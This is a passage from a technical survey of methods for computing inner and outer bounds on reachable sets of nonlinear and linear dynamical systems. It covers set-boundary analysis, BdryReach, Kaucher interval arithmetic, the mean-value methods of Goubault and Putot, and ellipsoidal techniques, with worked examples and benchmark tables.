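The proof uses the error limits only for reachable states, so an unreachable state might also satisfy the stricter inequalities. The theorem excludes this if the candidate is connected, but a set described by inequalities can have several disconnected pieces. Chen and colleagues therefore look for a *star point*, a point joined to every other point in the set by a straight line that stays within the set. To confirm one, a solver must show that $q_i$ increases in the direction away from the star point at every point on the surface $q_i(x) + u_i = 0$.

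In tests on nine systems with two to seven variables, the inner bound sometimes disappeared abruptly. For the Rössler system, a standard chaotic example, the width ratio relative to the method's own outer bound was about 0.5 at time 1.5, but the method had failed by time 1.6. For the Lorenz system, also chaotic, the ratio fell from about 0.65 at time 0.5 to 0.35 at time 0.6. These figures are for initial sets that are triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

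Xue, She and Easwaran (2017), in *Under-Approximating Backward Reachable Sets by Semialgebraic Sets*, search only for candidates that are connected. They work backwards from a target region in a system without inputs, which is the same problem with time reversed. Their inner bound is the set where a polynomial $V$ is at most 1. An optimisation program chooses $V$ so that it decreases along every straight line towards a chosen reachable state. This makes that state a star point of the set, so the method cannot produce a shape without one.

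A single polynomial can also describe a set more compactly than a collection of boxes. On a model of an oscillating synchronous machine, an earlier method that divides the state space into boxes needed 129 of them for its inner bound. Checking whether a state belongs to the set of Xue and colleagues takes only one evaluation of $V$.

Computing time rises steeply with the number of variables. The two-variable examples took between 3 and 223 seconds, but one with three variables took 1,227 seconds for a horizon of only 0.2. Most of this time went into the optimisation. Shorter time steps can also make the inner bound worse, because each step starts from the inner bound of the last one and carries its losses forward, as in the wrapping effect. On the Brusselator, a chemical model, four steps of 0.05 took 191 seconds and gave a smaller inner bound than a single step of 0.2, which took 8 seconds.

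### How tight are the results?

Kochdumper and Althoff compared their polynomial zonotopes with the published results of Chen and colleagues. Each width ratio in the table is the smallest over all coordinates, relative to that method's own outer bound.

| System (state variables) | Time | Chen and colleagues | Kochdumper and Althoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (2) | 3 | 0.7 in 55 s | 0.87 in 64 s |
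| Jet engine (2) | 4 | 0.8 in 56 s | 0.82 in 48 s |
| Rössler (3) | 1.5 | 0.5 in 165 s | 0.73 in 32 s |
| Lotka–Volterra (4) | 1 | 0.4 in 297 s | 0.32 in 238 s |
| Biological system (7) | 0.2 | 0.25 in 632 s | 0.89 in 82 s |

The comparison is not exact because Kochdumper and Althoff started from boxes drawn around the earlier initial sets, which made their problem harder, and the two programs ran on different computers. But those differences alone can't easily explain the large gain on the seven-variable system. The computation Kochdumper and Althoff's algorithm needs grows roughly as $n^{5.5}$ with the number of variables $n$, because a box has only $2n$ sides and the algorithm does not split them.

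Without splitting, each side remains large and its enclosure thick. Ren and colleagues address this in their tool BdryReach, which works in time steps and represents every set as an ordinary zonotope. The sides of a zonotope, or *facets*, are zonotopes of one dimension less and come in opposite pairs. To find a pair, the algorithm picks $n-1$ of the zonotope's line segments so that they span a flat surface, then moves from the centre as far as the remaining segments allow on either side of that surface.

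BdryReach then cuts the facets into smaller zonotopes that do not overlap. In the plane, for example, a zonotope with three segments is usually a hexagon. Sliding half of its outline along one segment sweeps out two parallelograms and leaves a third, and together the three cover the hexagon exactly. The older technique, halving a zonotope along one segment, often produces overlapping halves, which wastes computation.

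Ren and colleagues also changed how the candidate shrinks. Xue and colleagues' earlier version used polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces, and shrank the whole shape in proportion, so a problem at one spot on the boundary reduced its size in every direction. BdryReach shortens individual segments, starting with those that point most directly at the part of the boundary causing the problem.

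Ren and colleagues compared BdryReach with Kochdumper and Althoff's method, implemented in the CORA toolbox. The reference set here is the box around 1,000 simulated end states. The last column is for a longer run, where CORA found no inner bound for any of the seven systems.

| System (state variables) | Time | BdryReach | CORA | BdryReach at a later time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous machine (2) | 2.5 | 0.88 in 24 s | 0.57 in 37 s | 0.90 at 3 |
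| Rössler (3) | 1.5 | 0.76 in 28 s | 0.78 in 37 s | 0.60 at 2.5 |
| Lotka–Volterra (4) | 1 | 0.65 in 10 s | 0.34 in 335 s | 0.62 at 1.5 |
| Tank system (6) | 80 | 0.82 in 51 s | 0.63 in 201 s | 0.65 at 120 |
| Biological system I (7) | 0.2 | 0.96 in 2 s | 0.90 in 126 s | 0.41 at 1.3 |
| Biological system II (9) | 0.2 | 0.95 in 72 s | 0.88 in 188 s | 0.66 at 0.375 |
| Tank system (12) | 60 | 0.77 in 236 s | 0.56 in 1,835 s | 0.49 at 100 |

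The two tables use different reference sets, which affects their ratios. Both include the same Rössler and Lotka–Volterra problems, with the same initial boxes. Kochdumper and Althoff's method scores 0.73 on Rössler and 0.32 on Lotka–Volterra against its own outer bound, but 0.78 and 0.34 against the box of simulated states. Some of the difference may come from the settings, but it goes in the expected direction, since an outer bound makes the ratios too low and a box around samples makes them too high.

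BdryReach's advantage grows when the initial set is larger. On the six-variable tank system with an initial box 2.5 times as wide, its ratio at time 80 was 0.60, compared with 0.13 for CORA. A larger set has longer sides, whose images bend more, so splitting them helps more. BdryReach's linear-programming solver uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the theorem does not account for rounding errors.

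In *Inner Approximations of Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Systems using the Minkowski Difference*, Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff instead subtract the errors during the computation, without first computing an outer bound.

### Recent work on boundaries

Zhang and Yap (2026) use the boundary to obtain tighter *outer* bounds. They cover the image of the boundary with small boxes and fill in the middle. On a predator-prey model, covering the boundary to a tolerance of 0.01 took much less time than covering the whole set to a tolerance of 0.1. The tolerance had to be as small as 0.01 for the boxes to leave a gap in the middle. By the theorem of Chen and colleagues, that gap is an inner bound if one state in it is proven reachable, so the same computation could give both bounds, though Zhang and Yap use it only for the outer one.

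To handle maps that are not one-to-one, *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023) replaces the homeomorphism with an *open map*, which sends every open set to an open set. States inside the initial set still go to states inside the image, so the boundary of the image comes only from the boundary of the initial set. But part of the initial boundary can now land inside the image. The inner bound is still correct but may be smaller, because the candidate has to avoid these extra points as well as the true boundary.

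*Boundary Approach to Characterize the Inner and Outer Approximation of the Image* (2025) calls such stray pieces "fake boundaries". The paper studies functions from a disc to the plane and links the enclosing boxes into chains, which make the fake pieces easier to detect and remove. For $x^2$ on $[-1, 2]$, the value 1 is a fake boundary. Removing it would not be enough, because the images of the endpoints, 1 and 4, do not include the true boundary at 0. The interval from −5 to 0.9 contains reachable values and touches neither 1 nor 4, but its negative numbers are all unreachable.

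### Where the method fails

The boundary theorem assumes that each initial state leads to one final state, but with an input that varies in time, a state on the boundary can end up in many places. For example, in the system $\dot{x} = w$, the disturbance $w$ may take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 at any moment. If the initial set is $[-1, 1]$, the reachable set after ten seconds is $[-2, 2]$. A trajectory that starts at 1 can end anywhere between 0 and 2, and one that starts at −1 can end anywhere between −2 and 0. The enclosure of the boundary's image therefore covers the entire reachable set, and no inner bound remains.

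At earlier times in this example, the method still gives a valid inner bound, but a poor one. After five seconds the bound has shrunk to $[-0.5, 0.5]$, although the reachable set has grown to $[-1.5, 1.5]$. Kochdumper and Althoff, and Ren and colleagues, therefore restrict their methods to systems without inputs. The methods still apply to a system whose controller follows a fixed rule, if there is no disturbance and the combined equation for the system and controller is locally Lipschitz.

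An unknown quantity that stays constant, such as a vehicle's mass, is easier to handle because one can treat it as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero, apply the theorem to the enlarged system, and then drop the extra coordinate from the result. Each such quantity adds a dimension. Kochdumper and Althoff take the boundary theorem from *Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis*, which allows uncertain parameters when checking that a system reaches its goal and avoids danger.

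The method can give a wrong inner bound when the function has jumps. The earlier function adds 1 to the nonnegative numbers in $[-1, 1]$ and leaves the negative ones unchanged. It maps the end points to −1 and 2, so the method would accept the open interval between them, although the function never takes the value 0.5. For a system that mixes smooth motion with jumps, the method applies only to the stretches between jumps. Systems with delays, where the rate of change depends on past states, require a separate proof. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022) reports an extension to one class of delay equations.

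If the initial set is flat, every point in it is a boundary point. The enclosure then covers the whole reachable set, so the inner bound is empty, which is correct when the reachable set has no volume.

With many variables, the number of boundary pieces becomes the main obstacle. Goubault and Putot describe the boundary analysis in the polytope method as computationally demanding. If software cuts each edge of an $n$-dimensional box into $k$ parts, it divides the box into $k^n$ small boxes and the boundary into $2n\,k^{n-1}$ pieces. Tracking the boundary therefore reduces the count only if $k$ exceeds $2n$. With ten parts per edge, a two-variable problem has 40 boundary pieces and 100 boxes, but a twelve-variable problem has 2.4 trillion boundary pieces and only one trillion boxes. Each boundary piece is still smaller than a box in one direction, which makes its enclosure tighter.

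The number of facets also grows quickly with the number of segments in a zonotope, even without splitting. A zonotope in twelve dimensions with twelve independent segments has 24 facets. With 24 segments, the algorithm of Ren and colleagues must examine about 2.5 million combinations of eleven segments, each of which can contribute two facets. BdryReach avoids much of this growth because its shrinking step often removes segments, so the inner bound that starts the next time step usually has fewer segments than the outer bound it came from.

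## How can a bound on derivatives prove that values are reached?

If the slope of a function is at least 3 everywhere on an interval, then moving half a unit to the right of the middle raises the function by at least 1.5. Because the function is continuous, it also takes every value in between. This argument uses only the value in the middle and an outer bound on the derivative, yet it gives an inner bound on the function's range. Goubault and Putot apply it to the flow map of a differential equation. Their method can handle inputs that vary over time, which the set-boundary method cannot, but in its basic form it bounds each state variable separately.

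### Why plain interval arithmetic overestimates

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of numbers. The rules for adding and subtracting are

$$[a,b] + [c,d] = [a+c,\ b+d], \qquad [a,b] - [c,d] = [a-d,\ b-c].$$

The function $f(x) = x^2 - x$ increases from 2 to 6 on $[2,3]$, so its range is $[2,6]$. Interval arithmetic gives $[4,9] - [2,3] = [1,7]$, which is a correct outer bound but too wide, because the calculation lets the two occurrences of $x$ vary independently. To produce the value 7, $x$ would have to be 3 in the square and 2 in the subtraction.

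The mean-value theorem gives a tighter bound. For any $x$ in the interval, $f(x) = f(2.5) + (x - 2.5)f'(c)$ for some $c$ between $2.5$ and $x$. The slope $f'(x) = 2x - 1$ lies in $[3,5]$ on the interval, and $f(2.5) = 3.75$. The range therefore lies in $3.75 + [3,5] \times [-0.5, 0.5] = [1.25, 6.25]$.

### Intervals with reversed ends

A *generalised interval* may have its ends in reverse order, as in $[3,2]$. Mathematicians introduced them in the late 1960s to give interval arithmetic better algebraic properties. For example, $[2,3] + [-2,-3] = [0,0]$, whereas adding an ordinary interval to $[2,3]$ never gives $[0,0]$. *Kaucher arithmetic* extends the usual rules to reversed intervals.

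Goldsztejn (2012), in *Modal Intervals Revisited Part 1*, shows how to read its results as logical claims. Whether an interval means "for every value" or "there is a value" depends on the order of its ends and on whether it is an input or the result:

| Interval | As an input | As the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, such as $[2,3]$ | for every value in it | there is a value in it |
| Reversed, such as $[3,2]$ | there is a value in it | for every value in it |

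The claim puts all the "for every" parts first. An ordinary input and an ordinary result therefore give the claim that defines an outer bound, and a reversed input and a reversed result give the claim that defines an inner bound.

Goldsztejn gives the example $[-1,1] + [12,8] = [11,9]$. This means that for every $x$ between −1 and 1 and every $z$ between 9 and 11, some $y$ between 8 and 12 satisfies $x + y = z$. The claim is true because $z - x$ always lies in $[8,12]$. If $x$ may vary between −3 and 3, the sum becomes $[9,11]$. Its endpoints are now in increasing order, so the sum no longer guarantees a suitable $y$ for every $z$.

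The method needs only one kind of multiplication, that of an ordinary range of slopes $[a,b]$ by a reversed interval $[r,-r]$:

$$[a,b] \times [r,-r] = \begin{cases} [ar,\,-ar] & \text{if } a \ge 0,\\ [-br,\ br] & \text{if } b \le 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } a < 0 < b. \end{cases}$$

In each case the result depends on the slope closest to zero. Multiplying by the ordinary interval $[-r,r]$ would instead use the slope furthest from zero.

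These readings are valid only if each variable appears once in the formula. If we put $[3,2]$ directly into $x^2 - x$, we get $[9,4] - [3,2] = [7,1]$. Read as an inner bound, this would mean that $f$ takes every value from 1 to 7, which is false.

### The mean-value theorem for generalised intervals

The mean-value formula avoids this problem because each variable appears in it only once. Goldsztejn (2012), in *Modal Intervals Revisited Part 2*, proves the following. Let $f$ be a continuously differentiable function of $m$ variables on a box, let $c$ be a point in the box, and let $\Delta_i$ be an interval that contains every value of $\partial f/\partial x_i$ on the box. Then the result of

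$$f(c) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i\,(x_i - c_i)$$

in Kaucher arithmetic can be read as in the table, whether the intervals for the $x_i$ are ordinary or reversed. For $x^2 - x$ with the reversed input $[3,2]$, the formula gives

$$3.75 + [3,5] \times [0.5,-0.5] = 3.75 + [1.5,-1.5] = [5.25,\ 2.25].$$

The result is reversed, so $f$ takes every value between 2.25 and 5.25. Together with the earlier calculation, this gives

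$$[2.25,\ 5.25] \subseteq [2,\ 6] \subseteq [1.25,\ 6.25].$$

In a 2020 paper, Goubault and Putot state the theorem for several inputs without reversed intervals. The inner half-width is the sum of each input's radius times its smallest slope in absolute value, and the outer half-width uses the largest slopes instead. For example, take $f(x_1,x_2) = x_2^2 - 2x_1$ with both inputs in $[2,3]$. The value at the centre is 1.25. In absolute value, the slope in $x_1$ is 2 and the slope in $x_2$ is between 4 and 6. The inner bound is therefore $1.25 \pm 3$, or $[-1.75, 4.25]$, and the outer bound is $1.25 \pm 4$, or $[-2.75, 5.25]$. The true range is $[-2,5]$.

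Goldsztejn's proof uses Brouwer's theorem, so it also works for functions with several outputs. Suppose we want to show that $f(x) = x^2 - x$ takes the value 5 on $[2,3]$, where its derivative lies between 3 and 5. A straight line through $f(2.5) = 3.75$ with slope $s$ reaches 5 at $2.5 + 1.25/s$, which is in $[2,3]$ for every $s$ from 3 to 5. The actual slope between 2.5 and $x$ is $x + 1.5$, which is also between 3 and 5. The map from $x$ to $2.5 + 1.25/(x+1.5)$ is therefore continuous and sends $[2,3]$ into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some $x$ unchanged. At that $x$, about 2.79, $f$ equals 5. For a target of 5.5, a slope of 3 would require an input of 3.08, which is outside the interval, so the proof fails even though $f$ does take the value 5.5 on $[2,3]$.

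For a function with one output, the error shrinks with the square of the interval's width. On $[2,3]$, the inner and outer bounds on $x^2 - x$ differ by 1 at each end. Goldsztejn's example, $x^2$ on $[1, 1.2]$, has the same curvature and an interval one fifth as wide. Its inner and outer bounds are $[1.01, 1.41]$ and $[0.97, 1.45]$, which differ by 0.04 at each end, a difference 25 times smaller.

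### What happens when the slope may be zero

For $x^2$ on $[-1,1]$, the range of slopes is $[-2,2]$ and the value at the midpoint is 0. The multiplication rule gives 0, so the inner bound is the single point 0, although the true range is $[0,1]$. No formula could do better from the same information, because the constant function $f(x) = 0$ also has the value 0 at the midpoint and a slope between −2 and 2, and it takes no other value.

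The inner bound shrinks gradually as the smallest slope approaches zero. *Inner Approximated Reachability Analysis* (Goubault, Mullier and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with the Brusselator. Just before time 4, the slope of the second variable with respect to the first initial value lies between about −0.005 and 0.109. Because this range includes zero, the first initial value contributes nothing to the inner bound. The slope with respect to the second initial value lies between 0.031 and 0.204, so that value contributes only a little. The inner bound on the second variable is about 7% as wide as the outer bound, compared with 60% for the first variable.

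If the true slope does change sign, we can discard part of the input set, because an inner bound for the remaining inputs is also an inner bound for the full set. For $x^2$, we can keep only $[0.5, 1]$, where the slopes lie between 1 and 2. The formula then gives $0.5625 \pm 0.25$, or about $[0.31, 0.81]$.

If the slope range is merely too wide, *affine arithmetic* can narrow it. It writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, as in a zonotope, so it keeps track of variables that appear more than once. For $ab + b$ with $a$ in $[-2,0]$ and $b$ in $[1,3]$, interval arithmetic gives $[-5,3]$, while affine arithmetic gives the exact range $[-3,3]$. Goubault and colleagues tested both on ten steps of Newton's method for computing $1/a$, with $a$ between 1.95 and 2. The inner bound soon shrank to a point when they used plain intervals for the slopes, but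 with affine arithmetic it stayed so close to the outer bound that their plot shows no visible gap.

In their 2021 paper, Goubault and Putot use local slopes without the gaps that splitting leaves. They divide the box into nested rings around its centre and add up the rises that the slopes guarantee across each ring. For $x^2 - x$ with two rings, the slope is at least 3.5 between 2.25 and 2.75 and at least 3 elsewhere. A quarter of a unit at each slope gives a rise of at least 1.625, so the inner bound grows to $[2.125, 5.375]$. More rings bring it closer to $[2, 5.5]$, the largest interval inside the true range that is centred on 3.75. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of rings.

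The sum is valid only if the slope keeps the same sign over the whole box. For $x^2$ on $[-1,1]$, two rings would give $[-0.5, 0.5]$, which contains negative numbers.

### From functions to differential equations

The state of a system at time $t$ is a function of its initial state, so the theorem applies to each coordinate of the flow map $\varphi$. It needs the state reached from the centre of the initial set, and a range for the *sensitivity*, the matrix $J$ of derivatives of the final state with respect to the initial state. The sensitivity follows its own differential equation,

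$$\dot{J} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x(t))\,J, \qquad J(0) = \text{the identity matrix}.$$

Software for outer bounds can enclose both. Goubault and Putot (2017), in *Forward inner-approximated reachability of non-linear continuous systems*, use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval. Each time step works as follows:

1. Enclose the trajectory that starts at the centre of the initial set.
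2. Enclose the trajectories that start anywhere in the initial set.
3. Enclose the sensitivity, using the result of step 2 to bound $\partial f/\partial x$.
4. Apply the mean-value formula to each coordinate. If the result is reversed, it gives an inner bound, and otherwise there is none at this time.
5. Start the next time step from the enclosures of steps 1 to 3.

The decay equation $\dot{x} = -x$ with initial set $[-1,1]$ shows how this works. The centre stays at 0, and the sensitivity satisfies $\dot{J} = -J$ with $J(0) = 1$. The software first needs a rough interval that certainly contains $J$ up to time 1, and $[0,1]$ will do. It then expands $J$ as a polynomial in time and uses the rough interval only in the last term:

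$$J(t) = 1 - t + \frac{t^2}{2} - \rho\,\frac{t^3}{6}, \qquad \rho \in [0,1].$$

At time 1 this gives a sensitivity between 0.333 and 0.5, so the inner bound is $[-0.333, 0.333]$ and the outer bound is $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The true half-width of the reachable set is 0.368. With two more terms, the sensitivity lies between 0.367 and 0.375, so both bounds are nearly exact.

The inner bound at one time is not used to compute the next, so its own looseness does not build up. The enclosures do loosen over time, which shrinks the inner bound. An inner bound can also disappear and come back. Suppose an oscillator starts at rest from an unknown position between −1 and 1, so its position at time $t$ is the starting position times $\cos t$. After a quarter of a cycle, every trajectory passes through 0 and the range of positions is a single point. The range then widens again, and the inner bound can recover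 with it. A method that starts each step from the last inner bound would have nothing to start from once that bound disappeared.

Rounding errors are also easier to handle than in the boundary method. The software only has to round the enclosures outwards, which makes the inner bound smaller, and then round the final result inwards. The correctness of the bound thus depends almost entirely on the Taylor models. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) presents a format in which each time step's Taylor model comes with the data a computer needs to check a formal proof of it.

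### Inputs, and how well the method performs

An unknown constant, such as a control setting that stays fixed, counts as one more input with its own column in the sensitivity matrix. Recall the system $\dot{x} = w$, with $w$ between −0.1 and 0.1 and initial set $[-1,1]$, for which the boundary method has no inner bound left after ten seconds. If $w$ is constant, the state at that time is $x(0) + 10w$. The slopes with respect to $x(0)$ and $w$ are exactly 1 and 10, so the inner bound has half-width $1 + 10 \times 0.1 = 2$ and equals the whole reachable set, $[-2,2]$. This bound remains valid when $w$ may vary over time, because constant inputs are still allowed. If a constant input is not enough, the software can let the input take a different constant value in each time step, which adds a column for each step.

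In *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, Goubault and Putot (2019) study a car that steers itself towards a position by adjusting its acceleration. The car starts within 0.1 of position 0, and the two settings of its controller are known only to within 0.05. The outer bound proves that the car does not reach position 1 within five seconds. The inner bound proves that, for some initial state and settings, the car passes 0.95 within four seconds. Both bounds took one second to compute. They were further apart when the settings could vary over time.

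They also tested the method on a quadrotor model with 14 state variables. The outer bound for a five-second take-off took 6.3 seconds to compute, and both bounds together took 996 seconds, about 158 times as long. They had estimated in their 2020 paper that the extra computation would be a factor of the number of state variables plus the number of parameters, which would be around 14 here. The overhead was smaller on the Laub–Loomis model, a standard test with seven variables. Computing both bounds took 24 seconds, while other tools take between 1 and 20 seconds to compute an outer bound alone.

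Faster methods can give less tight bounds. On the Brusselator at time 4, Goubault and Putot's method took 1.26 seconds, while the method of Chen and colleagues took 89 seconds. But Goubault and Putot's smallest width ratio, relative to their own outer bound, was 0.28, compared with 0.55 for the slower method.

### One coordinate at a time

The basic method proves a separate interval for each coordinate, and the box formed by these intervals need not lie in the reachable set, as the function $(x,x)$ showed. This is why Wetzlinger and colleagues call it the "projection approach". Goubault and colleagues warn that the same is true of their plot of a neuron model with two variables. After 100 steps, their inner interval was only about 8% as wide as the outer one for the first variable, but 50% as wide for the second.

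A bound on one coordinate is enough if the question concerns only that coordinate, such as whether a vehicle exceeds a speed limit. The bounded quantity can also combine variables, such as the difference between two successive values in the Newton example. The program stops when they differ by less than 0.0005. The outer bound proves that it always stops by the fourth iteration. The inner bound shows that, for some inputs, the third iteration changes the value by up to 0.00077, so three iterations are not always enough.

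Goubault and Putot, in *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, describe an oscillator controlled by a neural network. Its two state variables end up almost on a curve, so the set of reachable pairs has almost no area and an inner bound on it is hard to find. The inner bound on the first variable alone still proves that this variable exceeds its limit of 1.

### Proving whole regions reachable

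A question about two variables together, such as whether a car is both close to the wall and fast, needs a *joint* inner bound. Goubault and colleagues obtained one in 2014 by cutting a candidate region into small boxes and testing each. For a function with two inputs and two outputs, they took 0.03 seconds to prove that the function reaches every point in 269 boxes, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of variables.

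The 2020 method, which assigns each input to one output, produces a single box without cutting anything. In the formula, the inputs assigned to an output widen its interval by their smallest slopes, and the others narrow it by their largest slopes. Goubault and Putot give the example

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{pmatrix} 5x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2 - 4 \\ x_1^2 + 5x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2 - 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [0.9, 1.1].$$

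The slope of each output with respect to its own variable lies between 6.8 and 9.2, and its slope with respect to the other variable lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Taken separately, each output reaches every value in $[-0.68, 0.68]$. For the joint bound, the other input can shift each output by up to $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$, so the whole square $[-0.64, 0.64]^2$ is reachable. The outer bound is $[-0.96, 0.96]^2$. If we assign each input to the wrong output, the inner bound is empty.

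Sometimes every assignment fails because the outputs depend strongly on both inputs. For $f = (2x_1^2 - x_1x_2 - 1,\ x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2)$ on the same inputs, the slopes at the centre are 3 and −1 for the first output and 2 and 2 for the second. If $x_2$ is assigned to the second output, it is only guaranteed to change that output by 0.18, while $x_1$ can change it by 0.22.

The solution is to change coordinates by multiplying $f$ by the inverse of the matrix of slopes at the centre. The new outputs are $(2f_1 + f_2)/8$ and $(3f_2 - 2f_1)/8$. The first has a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 in $x_1$ and the second between 0.9 and 1.1 in $x_2$, while their slopes in the other variable are at most 0.05 in size. This gives a box with half-widths of 0.08 and 0.085. In the original coordinates, the box is a tilted parallelogram inside the true range.

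The change of coordinates also improves accuracy on small boxes. Goldsztejn proves that for several outputs, the error in general shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box. In the example, however, restricting the inputs to within 0.01 of the centre, instead of 0.1, would limit the unwanted slopes to at most 0.005.

Such a region has positive volume only if there are at least as many uncertain inputs as state variables. Choosing the assignment can also be difficult, since twelve inputs and twelve outputs allow 479 million one-to-one assignments. Goubault and Putot tried every possible assignment on their small examples. For differential equations, they assigned each initial value to its own coordinate.

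A test of the joint method ran time backwards to find the positions from which a hovering quadrotor with ten state variables can reach a target region within half a second. The computation took 1.28 seconds with constant controls and 6.49 seconds with varying ones. The results looked very similar to those from a Hamilton–Jacobi grid method, but a precise comparison was not possible because that method's results were published only as pictures.

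### Using second derivatives

The mean-value formula replaces a function by a line whose slope is uncertain. The 2021 paper replaces it by a line with a known slope, plus a remainder that depends on the second derivative. The range of the line is easy to compute exactly. Given any outer bound on the remainder, adding its largest value to the lower end of the line's range and its smallest value to the upper end gives an inner bound on the range of the sum.

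For $x^2 - x$ on $[2,3]$, the line is $3.75 + 4(x - 2.5)$, with range $[1.75, 5.75]$. The remainder is $(x-2.5)^2$, which lies between 0 and 0.25, so the inner bound is $[2, 5.75]$.

| Method for $x^2 - x$ on $[2,3]$ | Inner bound | Outer bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | none | $[1, 7]$ |
| Mean-value formula | $[2.25, 5.25]$ | $[1.25, 6.25]$ |
| Two rings | $[2.125, 5.375]$ | $[1.375, 6.125]$ |
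| Line plus remainder | $[2, 5.75]$ | $[1.75, 6]$ |
| True range | $[2, 6]$ | $[2, 6]$ |

Goubault and Putot's own example is $x^3 + x^2 + x + 1$ on $[-\tfrac14, \tfrac14]$, whose true range is about $[0.797, 1.328]$. The new formula gives $[0.859, 1.25]$, and the mean-value formula gives $[0.875, 1.125]$. Part of the gain comes from a rough slope bound in the mean-value formula. Interval arithmetic puts the smallest slope at 0.5, but it is actually 0.6875, and using that value would give $[0.828, 1.172]$. The new bound is still wider than this, but its lower end is slightly worse.

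The refinements matter more for joint bounds, where a little looseness can leave no inner bound at all. In one example with two outputs, the mean-value formula gave no joint inner bound even after the change of coordinates. Ten rings and the second-order formula each gave one, and the two bounds were almost the same.

### Systems that move in steps

Some models update the state in discrete steps, by a rule $z_{k+1} = f(z_k)$. Goubault and Putot's 2021 paper compares two algorithms for these models. Algorithm 1 applies the joint method one step at a time, starting each step from the previous inner bound. Algorithm 2 treats all $k$ steps as a single function of the initial state and bounds that function's derivatives. It needs more computation, but its inner bound can vanish at one step and reappear at a later one.

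Algorithm 1 was fast on small models, and its inner bounds were close to the outer ones in the plots. It took 0.02 seconds for 25 steps of a model with two variables and 0.05 seconds for 60 steps of an epidemic model with three. When the number of recovered people in the epidemic model was known exactly at the start, the initial set was flat and only Algorithm 2 gave a non-empty result.

The difference was larger over 1,500 steps of a five-variable model of how honeybees choose a nest site. Algorithm 1 took 1.7 seconds, but its inner bound soon became empty and its outer bound widened sharply after 800 steps. Algorithm 2 took 57 seconds, and its inner bounds on the separate variables stayed close to its outer bounds throughout. Three of the five variables had exact starting values, so the reachable set could not contain a five-dimensional box.

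## How are inner bounds computed for linear and linearised systems?

A system is linear if its state changes at a rate equal to a fixed matrix times the state, plus the input. Software can compute the effects of the initial state and the inputs separately and then add them, even if the inputs vary over time. This gives inner bounds on the whole reachable set, not only on single coordinates, for linear systems with up to 200 state variables. A nonlinear system is nearly linear over a short time step, so related methods treat it as linear and subtract the error.

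### The reachable set as a sum

Write the system as $\dot{x} = Ax + u$, where the input $u$ may take any value in a set $U$ at any moment. The solution uses the *matrix exponential* $e^{tA} = I + tA + (tA)^2/2 + \dots$, which does for a matrix what $e^{at}$ does for a number:

$$x(t) = e^{tA}x_0 + \int_0^t e^{(t-s)A}\,u(s)\,ds.$$

The first term depends only on the initial state and the second only on the inputs. The reachable set is therefore

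$$R(t) = e^{tA}X_0 \oplus R_u(t),$$

where $R_u(t)$ contains the states that the inputs can reach from zero. The symbol $\oplus$ is the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. For the earlier system $\dot{x} = w$, with $w$ between −0.1 and 0.1 and initial set $[-1,1]$, the matrix $A$ is zero and its exponential is the identity, so the sum after ten seconds is $[-1,1] \oplus [-1,1] = [-2,2]$.

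If $X_0$ and $U$ are convex, then so is $R(t)$. A closed convex set is determined by its *extent* in each direction, which is how far it reaches that way. When two sets are added, their extents add too. This makes it easy to check whether an inner bound touches the boundary of the true set.

Three obstacles remain. The sum of two simple shapes may not be simple, $R_u(t)$ rarely has a simple formula, and a computer computes the matrix exponential only approximately.

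### One ellipsoid for each direction

An ellipsoid with centre $q$ and shape matrix $Q$ contains the points with $(x-q)^{T}Q^{-1}(x-q) \le 1$. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, but the sum of two ellipsoids is usually not one. *Ellipsoidal Calculus*, part of the documentation of a software package called the Ellipsoidal Toolbox, gives a formula for an ellipsoid inside the sum. Choose a direction $\ell$. The centre is $q_1 + q_2$, and the shape matrix is

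$$Q_\ell^- = \left(Q_1^{1/2} + S\,Q_2^{1/2}\right)^{T}\left(Q_1^{1/2} + S\,Q_2^{1/2}\right),$$

where $S$ is a rotation that makes $S\,Q_2^{1/2}\ell$ parallel to $Q_1^{1/2}\ell$.

If both centres are zero, each point of this ellipsoid has the form $Q_1^{1/2}v + Q_2^{1/2}S^{T}v$ for some vector $v$ of length at most 1. The first term lies in the first ellipsoid and the second term in the second, so the point lies in their sum. The new ellipsoid leaves out some of the sum because both terms use the same $v$, but $S$ is chosen so that it extends as far as the sum does in direction $\ell$.

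For example, suppose one ellipse has half-axes 2 (horizontal) and 1 (vertical), and the other has half-axes 1 and 2. For the horizontal direction, no rotation is needed and the formula gives a disc of radius 3. The disc touches the boundary of the true sum horizontally and vertically, but the sum extends to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ on the diagonals. For a diagonal direction, $S$ turns the second ellipse's vectors by about 37 degrees, which gives an ellipse with half-axes of 3.16 along that diagonal and 2.53 across it. The union of these inner ellipses over all directions is the exact sum.

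Kurzhanski and Varaiya, in *On ellipsoidal techniques for reachability analysis*, apply this idea to reachable sets. The inputs add a little to the set at each moment, and the shape matrix of each inner ellipsoid follows its own differential equation. The direction must follow $\dot{\ell} = -A^{T}\ell$ so that the ellipsoid touches the reachable set in direction $\ell(t)$ at every moment, not just at the end.

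In practice, software follows a finite number of directions. Each ellipsoid lies inside the reachable set, so their union is an inner bound, although it is generally not convex. Since the reachable set is convex, the smallest convex set containing the union is also an inner bound.

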